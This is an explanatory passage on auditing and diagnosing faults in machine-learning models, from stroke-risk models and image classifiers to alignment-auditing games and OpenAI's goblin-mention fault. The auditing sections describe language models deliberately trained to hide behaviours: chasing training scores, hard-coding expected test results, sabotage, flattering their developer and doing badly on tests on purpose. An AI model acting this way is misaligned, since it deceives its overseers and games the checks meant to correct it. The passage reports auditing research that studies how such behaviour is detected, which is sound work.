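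GPT-6 Astra also wrote a formula to imitate each model, using straight lines, lines that start to rise or fall at a certain value, and products of two inputs. These formulas accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' log odds, compared with 95.9% for a simpler formula that an analyst might fit. But they had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the simpler one, and a doctor could hardly understand a formula that long, even though they could test it.

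Liu and Yang repeated the audit for the two sound neural networks with the weights available, and the accuracy of the formulas rose only from 94.7% to 95.1%. Access to the weights may add little here because the inputs have names and a program can vary them one at a time, whereas varying one pixel of an X-ray would reveal almost nothing.

An accurate description of a model can also be wrong about patients. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the sound models, but only 11% held among patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs of inputs. Of the relationships left after a check against the training data, a third held, about the same share as for relationships found by a simple statistical scan.

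### Tools for images and for repairs

For images, researchers have replaced named inputs with words or with features from another network. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only a classifier's output probabilities. A language model writes a short description, an image generator draws it, and the classifier returns the probability of, say, "waterbird". The language model then revises the description to raise that probability. If the descriptions keep including lakes, the classifier probably relies on the background. This approach performed about as well as methods that use a network's weights or activations. It can find only patterns that the language model can describe and the generator can draw, so it would probably miss the invisible patterns behind adversarial examples.

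In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) took features from a second network, chosen because its features are easier for people to recognise, and fitted a small decision tree to predict which pictures the faulty network would misclassify. Using the tree, they found, for example, that the error rate for monasteries was about 25 percentage points higher when the picture lacked greenery. The method identifies the affected cases without explaining anything inside the faulty network. It may also separate cases that the faulty network represents in the same way, which grouping them by that network's own representation can't do. An engineer still has to decide whether the pattern is a shortcut and what to do about it.

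*EvalRx* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) automates the later steps as well. The system starts with a model's right and wrong answers, looks for patterns in the errors, and proposes a cause and a test that could refute it. If the hypothesis passes, the system first tries the type of repair that takes the fewest resources, such as a change to the prompt, and retrains the model only if simpler repairs fail and a person approves. It keeps a repair only if the model improves on held-out cases without getting unacceptably worse elsewhere. Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 10.9 percentage points in all 12 combinations of model family and input type tested.

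The evidence is better for the repairs than for the diagnoses. EvalRx makes it optional to keep separate data for testing an explanation, so the system may test it on the same cases that suggested it. A successful repair doesn't prove the explanation either, because the same repair might work for errors with different causes. An instruction to look at a picture twice is one example.

### Hidden behaviours in language models

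In an auditing game, researchers train a language model to have a hidden behaviour, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues had four teams with different levels of access investigate a model that secretly aimed for high scores in training instead of doing its tasks well. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams detected this. Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access contributed, and people who know the answer can't play again. Researchers at Anthropic therefore built an automated auditor with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that it solved the same game 13% of the time under realistic conditions.

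Sheshadri and colleagues extended the game to 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught the models these behaviours with either example conversations or invented documents describing them. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker and a stronger method. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a much less capable model than the best ones of late 2026. It could chat with the target, usually had one additional tool, and could make ten guesses.

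Chat alone led to a correct guess in 35.5% of runs. The most successful tools used a helper model to write many varied prompts for the target. One gave the target plain text to continue, without the usual conversation markers, and raised the success rate to 58.0%. Another had the target write the user's next message and reached 53.2%. Both require more control over the input than an ordinary chat window provides, but not access to the weights or activations.

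Five tools used the activations, including sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Their average effect depended on how the target model had learned its behaviour.

| Training of the target model | Average change in success rate with inside tools |
|---|---|
| Documents, weaker training against confessing | +6.7 points |
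| Conversations, weaker training against confessing | Less than 1 point |
| Documents, stronger training against confessing | −3.5 points |
| Conversations, stronger training against confessing | −3.8 points |

Some inside tools helped a lot with particular behaviours. One set of models was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a specific law came up. With chat alone, the investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs on one such model. A sparse autoencoder raised this to 8 by revealing features related to regulation, and an activation oracle raised it to 14, but two outside tools raised it to 15.

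Evidence from inside the model didn't always lead to the right hypothesis. For a model that cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, the autoencoder revealed features for the format of programming problems. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and never tested for cheating. Another internal tool changed the target's activations to make it more honest, but this often produced false confessions to faults the target didn't have. The investigator pursued these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

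The outside tools may have worked so well because they drew out traces of the training data. Some of the models gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. When the investigator had one of these models write the user's messages, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which suggested what to test. None of the inside tools helped with this behaviour. These results come from behaviours that researchers deliberately trained into a model, and such behaviours may leave clearer traces than accidental faults.

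Inside access was more valuable when the auditors had a precise question and the model refused to answer it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep a secret, such as the user's gender. One of these models refused to answer when asked about the secret, but its activations strongly indicated "female". In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) found that their tool matched or beat the best outside method on two of three such tasks. That outside method simply had the model complete a user message that began with words like "The secret is". Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a game in which outside access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

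Overt faults are easier to find. Anthropic tested its own pre-release audit on three models trained to sabotage the company openly and two harmless ones. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. Unlike GPT-6 Astra with the stroke models, this audit produced no false alarms, but it was tested on only five models, and the saboteurs did not try to hide what they were doing.

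### A fault that nobody planted

OpenAI's investigation of its models' mentions of goblins is a rare detailed account of diagnosing a real fault. The crucial clue was usage data showing that two thirds of the mentions came from the little-used "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI reasoned that the mentions would have been spread more evenly if the models had picked up a fashion from the internet. The clue led its staff to the score that rewarded Nerdy answers.

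Using Codex, the staff found that this score favoured mentions of the creatures in about three quarters of the datasets, compared with about half if such mentions had no effect on the score. This explained the goblins in Nerdy answers but not those elsewhere, so the staff tracked how often the words appeared during training with and without the Nerdy instruction. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, although the score applied only when the instruction was present. A search of the data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 then found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

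OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025 and withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026. Mentions then fell, but this is weak evidence that the underlying habit had changed, since the personality had produced two thirds of the goblins and removing it would have lowered the count anyway. GPT-5.5 was already in training when the staff found the cause. It never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the stopgap instruction in Codex, which was never to mention such animals unless they were clearly relevant. OpenAI also published a command that lets users remove this instruction and "let the creatures run free", so the habit was evidently still in the weights.

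### Does a cause in the data explain the model?

The methods differ most in how far they get beyond finding the affected cases.

| Method | Noticing | Finding the cases | Explaining the cause | Repairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | Only if the shortcut is visible in the picture | No | Can support a suspicion | No |
| GPT-6 Astra's queries | Yes, with many minor reports | Yes, if named inputs define them | No | No |
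| EvalRx | Starts from known errors | Yes | Tests a hypothesis | Yes, with a check on new cases |
| Inside tools in AuditBench | Sometimes | Not tested | Can suggest one | Not tested |
| OpenAI's usage and training records | After users complained | Yes | Yes, in the training | Yes, but too late for GPT-5.5 |

OpenAI traced the habit to the model's training without learning how the network produces it. That helped more with fixing the habit than knowing the mechanism would have, because if the staff had found a feature for whimsical creatures and turned it down, the next model could have learned the habit again from the same score.

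But the history wasn't enough to predict how the fault would spread. Someone who knew only that the score applied to Nerdy answers would have expected the goblins to stay there, and OpenAI needed separate measurements to find out that they had spread. Knowing the features can help predict this kind of spread, as the "toxic persona" feature did in the experiments on emergent misalignment.

Finding a cause in the data therefore helps explain how a model came to be as it is, but that is less than understanding the model. It is often enough to repair the model if the developer has the training records, knows what to search for and can afford to retrain. A hospital that rents a model doesn't have those records, and even a developer who has them may face misread scans that share an unrecorded property, such as their sharpness. For such a fault, it may be more useful to generate pictures that exaggerate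 whatever the classifier responds to, as Lang and colleagues did with photographs of the retina, and ask doctors what they see.
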